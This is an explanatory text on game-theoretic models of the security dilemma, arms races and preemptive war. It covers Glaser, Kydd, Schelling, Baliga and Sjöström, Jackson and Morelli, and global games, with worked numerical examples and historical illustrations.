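For simplicity, Glaser's basic theory divides opponents into security seekers and greedy states, though the book also considers states that differ in how determined they are to change the status quo. In his 2024 essay, he argues that the simple division misleads policymakers because many states are both greedy and insecure. Such a state would be prone to aggression even if it were certain that its adversary wanted only security, and feeling threatened makes it more aggressive.

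The greedy type in the two-type game cannot represent such a state because it is always hostile. Suppose a mixed state values peace at 1 when it feels safe and 0.3 when it feels threatened, and values attacking at 1.2 against a weak defender and 0.5 against a strong one.

| Defender | Value of holding back | Value of attacking | Mixed state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and unthreatening | 1 | 1.2 | Attack |
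| Weak and threatening | 0.3 | 1.2 | Attack |
| Strong and unthreatening | 1 | 0.5 | Hold back |
| Strong and threatening | 0.3 | 0.5 | Attack |

Any strong defender would deter a greedy state that felt safe regardless of what the defender did. A security seeker with g = 0.5 that did not feel threatened would leave even a weak neighbour alone. The mixed state holds back only from a neighbour that is both strong and unthreatening, and a neighbour may be unable to be both if the weapons that make it strong can also be used to attack.

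Glaser thinks Russia may be a mixed state. Some blame its 2022 invasion of Ukraine on Vladimir Putin's beliefs about Ukrainian history and Russian imperial nationalism, and others blame NATO's eastward expansion. Glaser offers a third explanation, in which Russia had expansionist aims in Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting it, and the prospect of Ukraine's membership then made Russia insecure as well.

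If so, the West probably never had a good option. Giving up expansion might have delayed the invasion without preventing it. Admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead raised the possibility of membership while leaving Ukraine outside. Glaser thinks this may have combined the drawbacks of both options, because it could frighten Russia without deterring it. This policy corresponds to the weak and threatening defender in the table.

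The table also suggests a possible objection. If attacking a strong defender were worth only 0.2 to Russia, less than the 0.3 it got from an uneasy peace, full membership would have deterred it despite making it feel less safe. So whether NATO had a good option depends on how strongly membership would have deterred Russia, as well as on whether Russia's motives were mixed.

Even purely defensive weapons may not help in the dispute over Taiwan. China regards the island as part of its territory, and weapons that could only repel an invasion would still make it harder for China to coerce Taiwan and might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. Glaser says this is strictly a dispute over the political status quo, not a security dilemma, although a security dilemma makes it worse. He now sees only two options for the United States, both bad: strengthen its commitment to Taiwan and risk a major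 war, or end its commitment to use force and perhaps invite an invasion.

The essay's subtitle is *How to Know When You're in a Security Dilemma*, but Glaser gives no test for separating insecure, greedy and mixed states. His definition implies one, which is to ask what a state would do if it were certain that its adversary wanted only security. Unlike a mixed state, a security seeker would then stop competing. Nobody can give Russia or China that certainty, so their rivals have to judge them by what they do while they are still afraid.

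## Military buildups as evidence of motives

Weapons are among the easiest things to observe about a rival, and governments often treat a buildup as evidence of what the rival wants. A buildup should alarm a rational observer less if peaceful states would often have armed in the same situation.

If 20 of North's 100 possible rivals are greedy and the other 80 are security-seeking, its mistrust is 0.20. Greedy rivals arm 90% of the time, so 18 of them arm. If security seekers also arm 90% of the time, 72 of them arm. The greedy share of armed rivals is then 18/90, so North's mistrust after seeing a buildup is still 0.20. If only 50% of security seekers arm, it rises to 18/58, or 0.31. If only 10% arm, it rises to 18/26, or 0.69.

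| Share of security seekers that arm | Mistrust after a buildup | Mistrust after restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

In general, observing a buildup multiplies the odds that a rival is greedy by the rate at which greedy states arm divided by the rate at which security seekers arm. If both types nearly always arm, a buildup is weak evidence of greed. It is informative only to the extent that security seekers would have refrained from arming.

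With g = 0.5 and l = 2, North's trust threshold is 0.20, so North is already at its limit and even a slightly informative buildup ends the peace. With g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, the threshold is 0.50, and North can tolerate a rise to 0.31 but not to 0.69.

### Why a peaceful rival might arm

The most obvious reason for a security seeker to arm is fear. What North infers from South's buildup therefore depends on whether North thinks South knows that North is peaceful. Glaser bases his rational account of spirals in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* on this point.

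Suppose security seekers that fear North arm 90% of the time, and those that trust North arm 10% of the time. If North thinks that all security seekers fear it, it expects 90% of them to arm, and a buildup leaves its mistrust at 0.20. The same buildup raises its mistrust to 0.31 if it thinks half of them fear it, and to 0.69 if it thinks none do.

Jervis had described the extreme case, in which a state is certain that its rival feels safe. Glaser, citing Kydd, points out that a buildup by South raises North's mistrust as long as North sees some chance that South feels secure. If North thinks nine in ten peaceful rivals fear it, it expects 82% of peaceful rivals to arm, and a buildup raises its mistrust only to about 0.22, but that is enough to end the peace if the threshold is 0.20. This also answers Glaser's own objection that a state that has learned nothing new has no reason to change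 its estimate, because a buildup is new information unless every peaceful state would have armed.

Changing beliefs also help explain why arming can leave a state less secure than before it started. Jervis wrote that a state that arms loses security because others arm in response. Glaser notes that this explains why the state is less safe than it was just after its own buildup, but not why it is less safe than before anyone armed. If South matches North's new tanks, the military balance may return to where it was, at a higher cost. But if each side now thinks the other is more likely to be greedy, both are in more danger than at the start.

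A state that seeks only security may still want weapons suited to taking territory, for reasons Glaser takes from Jervis. Attack may be much easier than defence, or the state may have promised to protect an ally. It may also need to recover territory lost at the start of a war, or hope to deter a war by threatening to counterattack. South's new tanks are therefore weaker evidence of greed if it has an exposed ally to defend than if it has no allies.

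Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous* similarly distinguishes arming that is a state's best way to achieve security from arming that isn't. If South's situation requires a buildup, a security seeker in its place would arm too, so North should learn little about South's motives from the buildup.

North may still have reason to worry. The buildup might show that South demands a higher level of security than North had thought, which could make South harder to deter even if it isn't greedy.

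### Kydd's spiral model

Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) models this inference as a game. Acharya and Ramsay call it the first formal treatment they know of in which states in a security dilemma lack information about each other.

1. Each state learns whether it is greedy or a security seeker.
2. Each receives a private message about the other's type. The message is right more often than it is wrong, and it makes the state either fearful or trusting.
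3. Each decides whether to attack.
4. If neither attacks, each decides whether to build arms, which are expensive but improve its chances in a war.
5. Each sees whether the other has built, and decides again whether to attack.

These messages represent intelligence that a state gathers for itself, not signals the other side sends. They explain how one rational state can be more afraid than another. Kydd finds it hard to see why greedy and security-seeking states should rationally draw different conclusions from the same public information. Because the messages are private, a state is uncertain about both the other's motives and how much the other fears it.

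According to Arlt's (2018) review of formal models, *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, nobody in the spiral equilibrium attacks before the building stage if the advantage of striking first isn't too large.

| Type | Builds arms? | Attacks afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, fearful or trusting | Yes | Yes |
| Fearful security seeker | Yes | Only if the other has built |
| Trusting security seeker | No | No |

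An example that leaves out the cost of arms and their effect on the other payoffs shows how beliefs change. If g = 0.2 and l = 0.8, the trust threshold is 0.50. The example also assumes that 20% of states are greedy and that three in four messages are correct. A message that the rival is greedy then raises a state's mistrust from 0.20 to 0.43, and a message that it is peaceful lowers it to 0.08. Both figures are below the threshold, so even a fearful state could keep the peace if neither state could build.

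A security seeker knows that all greedy rivals build, and that one in four peaceful rivals has received a misleading message about it and will build out of fear. A buildup therefore multiplies the odds that the rival is greedy by four. This raises a fearful state's estimate of the probability of greed from 0.43 to 0.75, and a trusting state's from 0.08 to 0.25. If the rival doesn't build, the state knows the rival is a trusting security seeker.

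When two fearful security seekers meet, both build up their militaries. Seeing the other's buildup raises each one's mistrust above the threshold for attacking, so both attack, although neither was afraid enough to do so at the start. This happens to one in sixteen pairs of security seekers in the example.

If only one of the two states is fearful, they avoid war. The fearful state builds up its military, sees that its rival has not, and calms down. The trusting state sees the buildup, but its mistrust is only 0.25, and it knows that its own restraint will reassure a peaceful rival. Its restraint is risky, because a greedy rival will attack it anyway.

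The spiral requires that neither state know how afraid the other is. If a fearful North knew that South feared it, it would expect even a peaceful South to arm, so its mistrust would stay at 0.43. If North knew that South trusted it, it would expect a peaceful South not to arm and would rightly treat a buildup as proof of greed. A peaceful South's buildup can therefore mislead North only if North is unsure whether South was frightened.

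In Kydd's model, war between security seekers also requires an advantage to striking first. Without one, a state that expected an attack would lose nothing by waiting for it, and l in the payoff table would be 0.

In another equilibrium of the game, fearful security seekers also refrain from building, to signal that their motives are peaceful. Only greedy states then build, so every buildup reveals greed. Kydd finds that weak states and states that would suffer especially from arms races and war are the most likely to hold back. This is probably because such states have more to gain from avoiding a race than from entering one. If so, a buildup by one of them should worry its neighbours more, because a security seeker in the same position would probably have refrained.

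Kydd applies the model to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. He mentions a 1907 interview with a *Daily Telegraph* reporter in which Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed that Germany was building its navy to use against Japan. If the British had believed him, they would have had less reason to take the fleet as evidence of hostility towards them. But Germany could have offered the same explanation even if it did plan to challenge Britain. Kydd calls the Kaiser's claims "preposterous" and writes that they only made relations worse.

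### Rational fear and bias

The statesmen Jervis described assume that everyone knows they are peaceful, so they misread buildups because they do not expect peaceful rivals to be afraid of them. If half of all peaceful rivals are in fact afraid, 31 in 100 rivals that arm are greedy, but a government that assumes none are afraid will think 69 in 100 are greedy.

This may have happened to Edward Grey, whose argument about Berlin implied that Germany had little to fear from the British fleet. If Germany had little to fear, its own fleet was strong evidence of hostile aims. But the British fleet threatened German colonies and trade, which gave even a peaceful Germany a reason to build ships. Grey could still have been right about German motives, but he had less reason to be confident than his argument implied.

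Jervis gives a similar example from between the world wars. Ramsay MacDonald, explaining British policy on naval disarmament to the Japanese, said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis argues that the problem was the consequences of British policy, whatever the British wanted. A government that believes its good intentions are obvious will underestimate how many peaceful states would arm against it.

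Someone with this bias can still apply Bayes' rule perfectly, because the mistake is in their estimate of how often security seekers arm. A critic who accuses a government of this bias therefore has to show that it had good evidence of the other side's fear and ignored it, not just that it became more afraid after a buildup.

Another test is whether the government also learns from restraint. If half of all security seekers arm, North's mistrust rises to 0.31 after a buildup and falls to 0.05 after restraint. North will see a buildup in 58 cases out of 100 and restraint in 42, so its average mistrust afterwards is still 0.20. A rational observer can't expect to become more mistrustful whatever it sees. A government that grows more suspicious when its rival arms, but no less suspicious when the rival shows restraint, is not following Bayes' rule.

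*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's later work in the laboratory and found that cooperative moves left people more uncertain about their partners than the model predicted. So people may learn too little from restraint, even when they have no history of conflict with the other side.

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what spirals consist of, and argues that different kinds have different causes and need different solutions. In a spiral caused by the security dilemma, he writes, a state takes threatening measures "deliberately and wittingly". Like Kydd's fearful security seekers, such a state already understands how its weapons look to others.

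### Arms as proof of wealth

A buildup can also change a rival's beliefs about things other than motives. Glaser argued in a 1992 article that analysts often overlook how military strategy affects an adversary's view of the defender's resolve. In another model, *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), Kydd set out the hawks' view that arms races are contests between states with opposed aims. In this model, one state doesn't know how much its rival can afford to spend on arms.

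In the game Arlt describes, two states bargain over something they can divide. One makes an offer, and if the other rejects it, both can spend part of their income on arms. They then have another chance to reach agreement before deciding whether to fight. Arms improve a state's chances in war, and therefore the terms it can demand, but they leave less money for everything else.

Suppose the two states dispute a territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A rich challenger could build enough arms to win 70% of the time, while a poor one would win only half the time. Leaving aside the cost of the arms, war is worth 0.6 to a rich challenger and 0.4 to a poor one. The defender doesn't know which it faces and offers half the territory. A poor challenger accepts, but a rich one refuses and builds more than a poor state could afford. The defender now expects only 0.2 from a war, so it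 does better to give up 0.6 of the territory and keep 0.4.

In Kydd's model, a military buildup reveals a state's wealth. It doesn't reveal greed, because both states already know that the other wants more. The states don't race if they know each other's incomes. They may race if one is uncertain about the other's income, but the race ends in a settlement and they never go to war.

Arlt finds it surprising that uncertainty doesn't lead to war here, since it does in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. But the hawk model, unlike the earlier one, also assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over and that neither gains by striking first. The peaceful result may owe as much to these assumptions as to what a buildup reveals.

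### Arms as deterrence

In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) remove uncertainty about motives and wealth. In each period, two countries simultaneously choose how much to arm, then see each other's forces and decide whether to go to war. Neither country learns anything about the other's type from a buildup, but the buildup changes whether an attack would be worthwhile.

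If war is extremely costly, the countries can live in peace without arms. If it is very cheap, they may fight even when evenly matched, to avoid the expense of arming for years to come. Between these extremes, no level of arms can guarantee peace, except in special cases. If both countries had large forces and neither wanted war, either could save money by cutting its own. But if both had small forces, either could arm heavily and conquer the other.

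The countries therefore choose among different levels of arms at random. Jackson and Morelli show that these must include three kinds. *Doves* arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, *hawks* arm heavily and attack doves, and *deterrents* arm just enough to keep hawks from attacking them. In practice, the choices may appear random only because outsiders cannot see what drives them, or because different countries each settle on a different level.

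A one-period version shows why doves, hawks and deterrents can coexist. Suppose a deterrent force costs 1, a hawk's force costs 2, and a dove spends nothing. A hawk that attacks a dove gains 4, and the dove loses 5. In equilibrium, 20% of countries are hawks, 25% are doves and 55% are deterrents. A dove loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, the same as the cost of a deterrent force. A hawk spends 2 and gains 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, for a net loss of 1, so no choice does better than the others. War occurs in the 10% of pairs that match a hawk with a dove.

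Making conquest more effective can reduce the number of wars. If a hawk gains 5 from a dove and the dove loses 8, the equilibrium has 12.5% hawks and 20% doves, and war occurs in only 5% of pairs. Being a dove is now more dangerous, so countries accept it only if hawks are rarer. Being a hawk is more profitable, so doves must become rarer too, and more countries choose deterrence.

Jackson and Morelli also consider what happens if a dove can sometimes buy off a hawk with a binding agreement. As such agreements become easier, war becomes less common overall, but hawks become more common, and war is more likely whenever no agreement is available. They argue that this matches changes in armaments and conflict between 1816 and 2000. The match only weakly supports the model, because much else changed over those years, including the arrival of nuclear weapons. Arlt also objects that arms in this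 model last only one period, whereas real weapons accumulate.

The three models make different predictions about who fights. In Kydd's spiral model, two equally armed security seekers can go to war because each one's buildup has frightened the other. In Jackson and Morelli's model, unless war is cheap, equally armed countries do not attack each other and hawks attack doves. In Kydd's hawk model, nobody fights, and an arms race ends when one side shows it can afford to continue and the other makes concessions.

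The models also predict different outcomes when a state makes a large unilateral cut in its arms. In the spiral model, the cut can persuade a frightened rival that the state is peaceful. In the hawk model, it weakens the state's bargaining position, so the rival can demand more. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a heavily armed rival attacks.

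## How a small fear of aggressors can spread

A 5% chance that a rival is greedy does not rule out peace if the trust threshold is 0.20. But a government may also worry that its rival will arm because it fears a 5% chance of facing a greedy opponent, and that the rival has the same worry about it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such worries could build on each other until two rational players attacked, even though the original danger was too small to make either attack.

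The analysis became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. There Schelling (1980) imagines taking a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either belief gives the burglar a reason to shoot first.

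### Why fear need not compound

Schelling considered giving each layer of suspicion its own probability, but these would have been unrelated guesses. He instead assumed that each side had some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a real preference for war, and that both sides knew these chances. He also assumed that the two sides would choose peace whenever it was the best outcome for both.

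In his main example, g and l are both 0.5, so the trust threshold is also 0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking anyway, both know this is too low to make the other attack in self-defence, so neither has anything to fear beyond that 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, its opponent attacks to protect itself, and the dangerous side foresees this and always attacks too. Fear either leaves the chance of attack where it began or makes attack certain, and never raises it from 20% to, say, 40%.

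Schelling had to change how the players decide in order to get gradual escalation. If the householder and the burglar shoot out of nervousness, each one's fright makes the other more likely to fire. If a country decides by vote and its voters tolerate different amounts of danger, more of them vote to attack as the danger grows. A country with an imperfect warning system can also respond to danger by making the system more sensitive. It is then less likely to miss a real bomber but more likely to mistake a seagull for one and attack by accident, which gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

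Both sides would gain from less sensitive systems, but neither can see how long the other would wait for certainty before retaliating. Schelling suggested that the richer side might benefit from paying to improve the other's warning system.

### Private costs of arming

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) showed that fear can spread between rational players even in a model with no nervousness, voting or false alarms. Like Schelling's voters, its players differ in how much danger they will tolerate, but each country has a single leader whose tolerance the other side cannot see.

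Two players decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Arming costs a player c, which only that player knows. A player that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d, and one that arms alone gains µ.

| | Opponent arms | Opponent stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Player arms** | −c | µ − c |
| **Player stays unarmed** | −d | 0 |

The cost c includes more than money. One leader may enjoy the prestige of nuclear weapons, while another would rather spend the money on reducing poverty. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two sides' costs are independent, so a player learns nothing about its opponent's cost from its own.

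If p is the chance that the opponent arms, arming is worth (1 − p)µ − c on average and staying unarmed is worth −pd. The player therefore arms if

c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

A player whose cost is below µ arms even if p is zero, so it is a greedy type. A player whose cost is between µ and d is a security seeker. When its payoffs are rescaled to the standard form, g = µ/c and l = (d − c)/c, and its trust threshold is (c − µ)/(d − µ). Security seekers with low costs therefore have low thresholds, so a small danger is enough to make them arm.

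Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 8, with d = 10 and µ = 0.4. Only the 5% of types with costs below 0.4 are greedy. If players expect a share p of types to arm, the share that wants to arm is

p′ = (0.4 + 9.6p)/8 = 0.05 + 1.2p.

| Step of reasoning | Highest cost at which a type arms | Share of types that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 27% |
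| 5 | 3.0 | 37% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 5.2 | 65% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 9 | 8.0 | 100% |

These are steps in the players' reasoning, not moves in time. A security seeker with a cost of 4 has a threshold of 0.375, so the 5% of rivals that are greedy are far too few to make it arm. But it also has to count the rivals that will arm because they fear greedy types, and those that will arm because they fear the frightened ones. By the sixth step, half of its possible rivals arm, so it arms too.

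If every security seeker had a cost of 4, peace would still be possible with 5% of types greedy. The differences in their costs make it impossible, because each frightened group is large enough to frighten the next. Even if µ is cut to 0.04, so that only one type in 200 is greedy, everyone still arms, though the reasoning takes 18 steps instead of nine.

This chain of reasoning is long, and it works only if each player trusts the other to follow it. A leader who stopped after three steps would expect 18% of rivals to arm, and would arm only if their own cost was below about 2.1. But leaders who already expect hostility can conclude that they should arm without such a long chain.

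### The multiplier condition

Whether fear spreads to everyone depends on how common the different costs are. Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c.

The left side is the average loss from staying unarmed if every type with a lower cost arms. The right side is the cost of arming. The condition therefore means that each type would rather arm if it expects every type with a lower cost to arm. When it holds, universal arming is the only equilibrium for any µ above zero, however small.

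If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, half of all types have costs below 4. A type with a cost of 4 would lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average by staying unarmed, so it arms. If low costs are rarer, with F(c) = (c/8)², only a quarter of types have costs below 4. The average loss is then 2.5, so the same type stays unarmed.

With this second distribution and µ = 0.4, only 0.25% of types are greedy, and arming stops at about 0.3%. The smaller number of greedy types explains only part of the difference, because if µ rises to about 1.8, so that 5% of types are greedy again, arming still stops at about 12%. Universal arming remains an equilibrium in both cases, but it is no longer the only one.

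Fear also does not spread if governments know each other's costs of arming fairly well. Suppose 5% of types are greedy and the other 95% have costs close to 4. A security seeker that stays unarmed then loses an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, far less than the cost of arming. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their result requires a lot of uncertainty about the size of the payoffs, although everyone can be nearly sure that the opponent is not greedy.

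*The Hobbesian Trap*, by Baliga and Sjöström, adds types that would not arm even against an armed opponent, because c is greater than d. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12, one type in six is like this, and p′ becomes 0.033 + 0.8p. In the earlier example, each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of rivals expected to arm led another 12% to arm. Now it leads only another 8% to arm, and arming stops at 17%. Universal arming is no longer an equilibrium, because some types never arm.

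### When one side's preferences are known

The fear spreads only if each side is unsure of the other. Suppose costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 8, but everybody knows that North's cost is 4. South's security seekers no longer have to worry that North might be one of the easily frightened types, so they can stay unarmed if they expect North to do the same. North then faces only the 5% chance that South is greedy, which is too small to make North arm.

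The same reasoning works whenever North's known cost is at least 0.88, which is true of 89% of types. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, but peace is now possible.

In the earlier two-type example, both sides armed even though everyone knew that North was peaceful, because North's mistrust of South was above its threshold. Making North's preferences public prevents small fears from growing, but it does not help if North's original fear of South is too large.

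### Saying "hawk" or "dove"

Cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody, seems unlikely to help two governments that don't know each other's preferences. Every type wants its opponent to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so every type has a reason to sound peaceful. Talk also can't prevent an arms race by having all the tougher types say that they are tough and the rest say that they are peaceful. If these messages made any difference, the toughest types would do better to lie.

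Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk helps. Types with intermediate costs say "hawk", while the toughest types, whose costs are lowest, and the most peaceful types both say "dove".

| Messages | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Both say "dove" | The toughest types arm and the most peaceful types do not |
| One says "hawk" and the other "dove" | Both arm |
| Both say "hawk" | Neither arms |

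Two players who both say "hawk" can trust each other because the toughest types never say it. Those types say "dove" because they plan to arm anyway and want to find the other side unarmed. The most peaceful types also say "dove", since this gives them the best chance of peace. They risk being exploited by a tough type, but they accept that risk because arming is so costly for them. Intermediate types find arming cheaper, so they are less willing to take the risk. They say "hawk" to learn what the other side will do and match it.

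This also makes the most peaceful types safer. When a government hears "dove", it knows its rival does not have an intermediate cost, so the fear of greedy types can no longer spread through the intermediate types to the most peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, compare the intermediate types to a firewall.

With costs spread evenly from 0 to 8 and µ = 0.4, types with costs below about 1.5 are the toughest and those with costs above about 2.9 are the most peaceful. With talk, neither side arms in 44 of every 100 pairs, both arm in 32, and only one arms in 24. Without talk, both sides would arm in all 100.

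Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can make arming as rare as one likes if µ is small enough. In this example, µ has to be very small.

| Gain from arming alone (µ) | Share of greedy types | Share of types that arm after talking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 44% |
| 0.04 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.004 | 0.05% | 6% |
| 0.0004 | 0.005% | 2% |

Talk also works only if both sides expect it to. There is always an equilibrium in which they ignore each other's messages and arm. In another equilibrium, they use the messages but avoid arming in only about half of cases, even when there are almost no greedy types.

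A larger µ makes it more tempting to say "dove" and then arm. Intermediate types resist this temptation only if there are enough other hawks, with whom they can avoid an arms race. More types therefore have to say "hawk" as µ rises. In this example, no division into three groups works once µ is above about 0.61, when just under 8% of types are greedy.

Baliga and Sjöström do not apply their result to decisions to start a war when striking first brings a large advantage, because many actors would then attack even a peaceful opponent and the main problem would be to deter them. They add that talk cannot bring peace if every security seeker has a low cost of hostility. They compare this result with Acharya and Ramsay's finding that talk fails when the two sides' information is correlated.

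### Examples from diplomacy

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the different strategies with naval talks between Britain and Germany. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed that both countries stop building battleships for a year, and Germany took a hawkish position. Baliga and Sjöström treat this as a sincere dove meeting a hawk and say that an arms race followed, although the two countries had already been competing for years. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the agreement, so in the model Germany is a tough type saying "dove" to a peaceful one.

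They also describe Ronald Reagan as a hawk who later reached successful arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. This example fits the model less well, since a hawk in the model avoids an arms race only if the other side also says "hawk".

Talk can also spread fear. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants his own country to act hostilely. Unlike the rival country, he knows his leader's costs, and he makes a public provocation only if it will push the leader from restraint into hostility. The rival knows this, so it is more likely to prepare for hostility after a provocation, and its preparations give the leader a reason to be hostile. Neither side does well to ignore the extremist if it expects the other to react.

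The absence of a provocation is also bad for peace. The extremist stays quiet when the leader will be hostile anyway, so his silence makes the rival more suspicious. Baliga and Sjöström suggest Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 as an example of a provocation.

### Fear in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, tested whether people would arm and attack when they had nothing material to gain. They paired 228 undergraduates at Monash University for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend a dollar on a rocket, which the instructions called a token. In any round, a player could pay 1.50 dollars to attack.

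A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the victim's past lottery earnings and 90% of its future ones. If they had equal numbers, a strike ruined both players, and a strike by the player with fewer rockets ruined only the attacker. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never buy a rocket or strike.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which a player struck |
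|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Players do not see each other's rockets | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and they can trade | 26 | 27% |

When players could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead of the other in 17 pairs. The leader struck in 13 of these, nine times at the first opportunity. When the rockets were hidden, players spent about as much on them but rarely struck, since they could not tell whether they were ahead. In the version with trade, the players could share seven dollars each round instead of their lottery earnings if they agreed on how to divide it. A strike ended this option.

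Abbink and colleagues attribute the arming and the strikes mainly to fear. They also cite an earlier experiment by Abbink and de Haan, in which up to 80% of participants struck even though striking brought no material gain. But fear cannot explain every strike. When rockets were visible, three players struck in the last round, although they were ahead and their opponents could no longer hurt them. Abbink and colleagues suggest these players may have acted out of spite.

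The experiment shows that people sometimes attack opponents who have no material reason to attack them, but it doesn't test whether fear spreads the way Baliga and Sjöström describe. Rockets cost every player the same, so there were no low-cost types to frighten the others. A direct test would have to give players different private costs and compare an even spread of costs with one in which low costs are rare.

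## Preemption when neither side is sure what the other has seen

Fear spread through the arms-race game because each leader had a private cost of arming, unrelated to the other's. It can also spread between two governments that have the same interests but read the same situation slightly differently. Suppose each asks its own analysts how much a surprise attack would gain with today's weapons. Their estimates are close but not exact, so neither government knows precisely what the other has concluded.

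In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied this kind of situation as a *global game*, in which chance picks the payoffs from a range and each player observes them with some error. They proved that with two players and two actions, shrinking the error towards zero can leave only one outcome, even if the same game without error has two equilibria.

### How tiny errors select one equilibrium

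In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through an example with two investors. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other does not. Staying out pays 0. If both know θ, each invests when it is above 1 and stays out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

Now suppose each investor sees only a private estimate of θ, with a standard error of 0.5. An investor whose estimate is above 1 invests regardless of what the other does. One whose estimate is slightly below 1 knows that the other's may well be above 1, and so invests too. Repeating this argument lowers the cut-off for investing from 1 to 0.68, then 0.56, then 0.52. Similarly, investors with estimates below 0 stay out, so those with estimates slightly above 0 stay out too, and repeating the argument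 raises this cut-off from 0 to 0.32, then 0.44, then 0.48. The two cut-offs converge to 0.5, so the only strategy left is to invest when the estimate is above 0.5 and stay out when it is below. With smaller errors, the cut-offs still converge to 0.5 but take more steps.

If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both investors know that investing together would give each about 0.4, yet neither invests. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, attributes this waste to their deciding separately.

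The cut-off is at 0.5 because an investor whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, however small the errors are. The investor therefore sees an even chance that the other will invest. In a symmetric game, an action is *risk-dominant* if it is the best choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action.

With the standard payoffs, restraint at even odds is worth 0.5 − 0.5l and hostility is worth 0.5g. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant only if

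1 − g ≥ l,

which is the same as a trust threshold of at least 0.50. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, restraint at even odds is worth −0.5 and hostility 0.25. Two governments with these payoffs could keep the peace at a mistrust of 0.20 if they both knew the payoffs exactly. If each has to estimate them, peace can fail even though neither government is greedy.

Morris and Shin note that van Damme later linked this "grain of doubt" effect to Schelling's work on surprise attack. Schelling had found that a 20% chance of attack need not grow, but his players both knew the chance was 20%, and players with private estimates lack that shared knowledge.

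Tiny errors can also rule out the bad outcome in the investment example, because when θ is above 1, investing is best even if the other side stays out. In this game, private errors can make peace impossible, but they can't rule out mutual hostility. It remains an equilibrium whatever the two sides observe, because the standard payoffs never make peace the best choice against a hostile opponent.

### Predatory and preemptive motives

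In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) applied this reasoning to two armed groups that face each other indefinitely. In each period, each group chooses peace or attack. If both choose peace, each gets a benefit and the game continues. If either attacks, the peace ends for good, and each side's payoff depends on who struck first.

The payoff table still applies if 1 stands for lasting peace and 0 for a war that both sides start at once. A group then has two possible reasons to attack. The *predatory* motive, g − 1, is what it would gain by attacking a group that would have stayed peaceful. The *preemptive* motive, l, is the loss it would avoid by attacking a group that is about to attack it.

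If both groups know the benefits of peace exactly, peace is an equilibrium whenever g is at most 1. The size of l makes no difference, because neither group expects a surprise attack while the peace holds. If each group sees the benefits with a tiny private error, peace survives only if 1 − g is greater than l. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the added danger *strategic risk*, because it comes from not knowing what the other side will do. Attacks on a peaceful group become extremely rare as the errors shrink, but l still determines whether peace is possible.

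### Larger arsenals

More weapons make every kind of war worse, so their effect is easier to see without fixing the payoff of war at 0. Let F be the payoff from launching a surprise attack, W from a simultaneous attack and S from suffering a surprise attack. For peace to hold, lasting peace must be worth at least F without strategic risk and more than F + (W − S) with it. The following numbers are invented.

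| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Peace must be worth, without strategic risk | Peace must be worth, with strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Extremely destructive | −5 | −5.1 | −5.2 | −5 | −4.9 |

Without strategic risk, every increase in weapons makes peace easier to sustain by making a surprise attack less attractive. When there is strategic risk and lasting peace is worth 1, peace survives with light weapons and with extremely destructive ones, but not with those in between. Intermediate weapons reduce the attacker's gain a little and the victim's payoff a lot, so each side has more reason to strike first.

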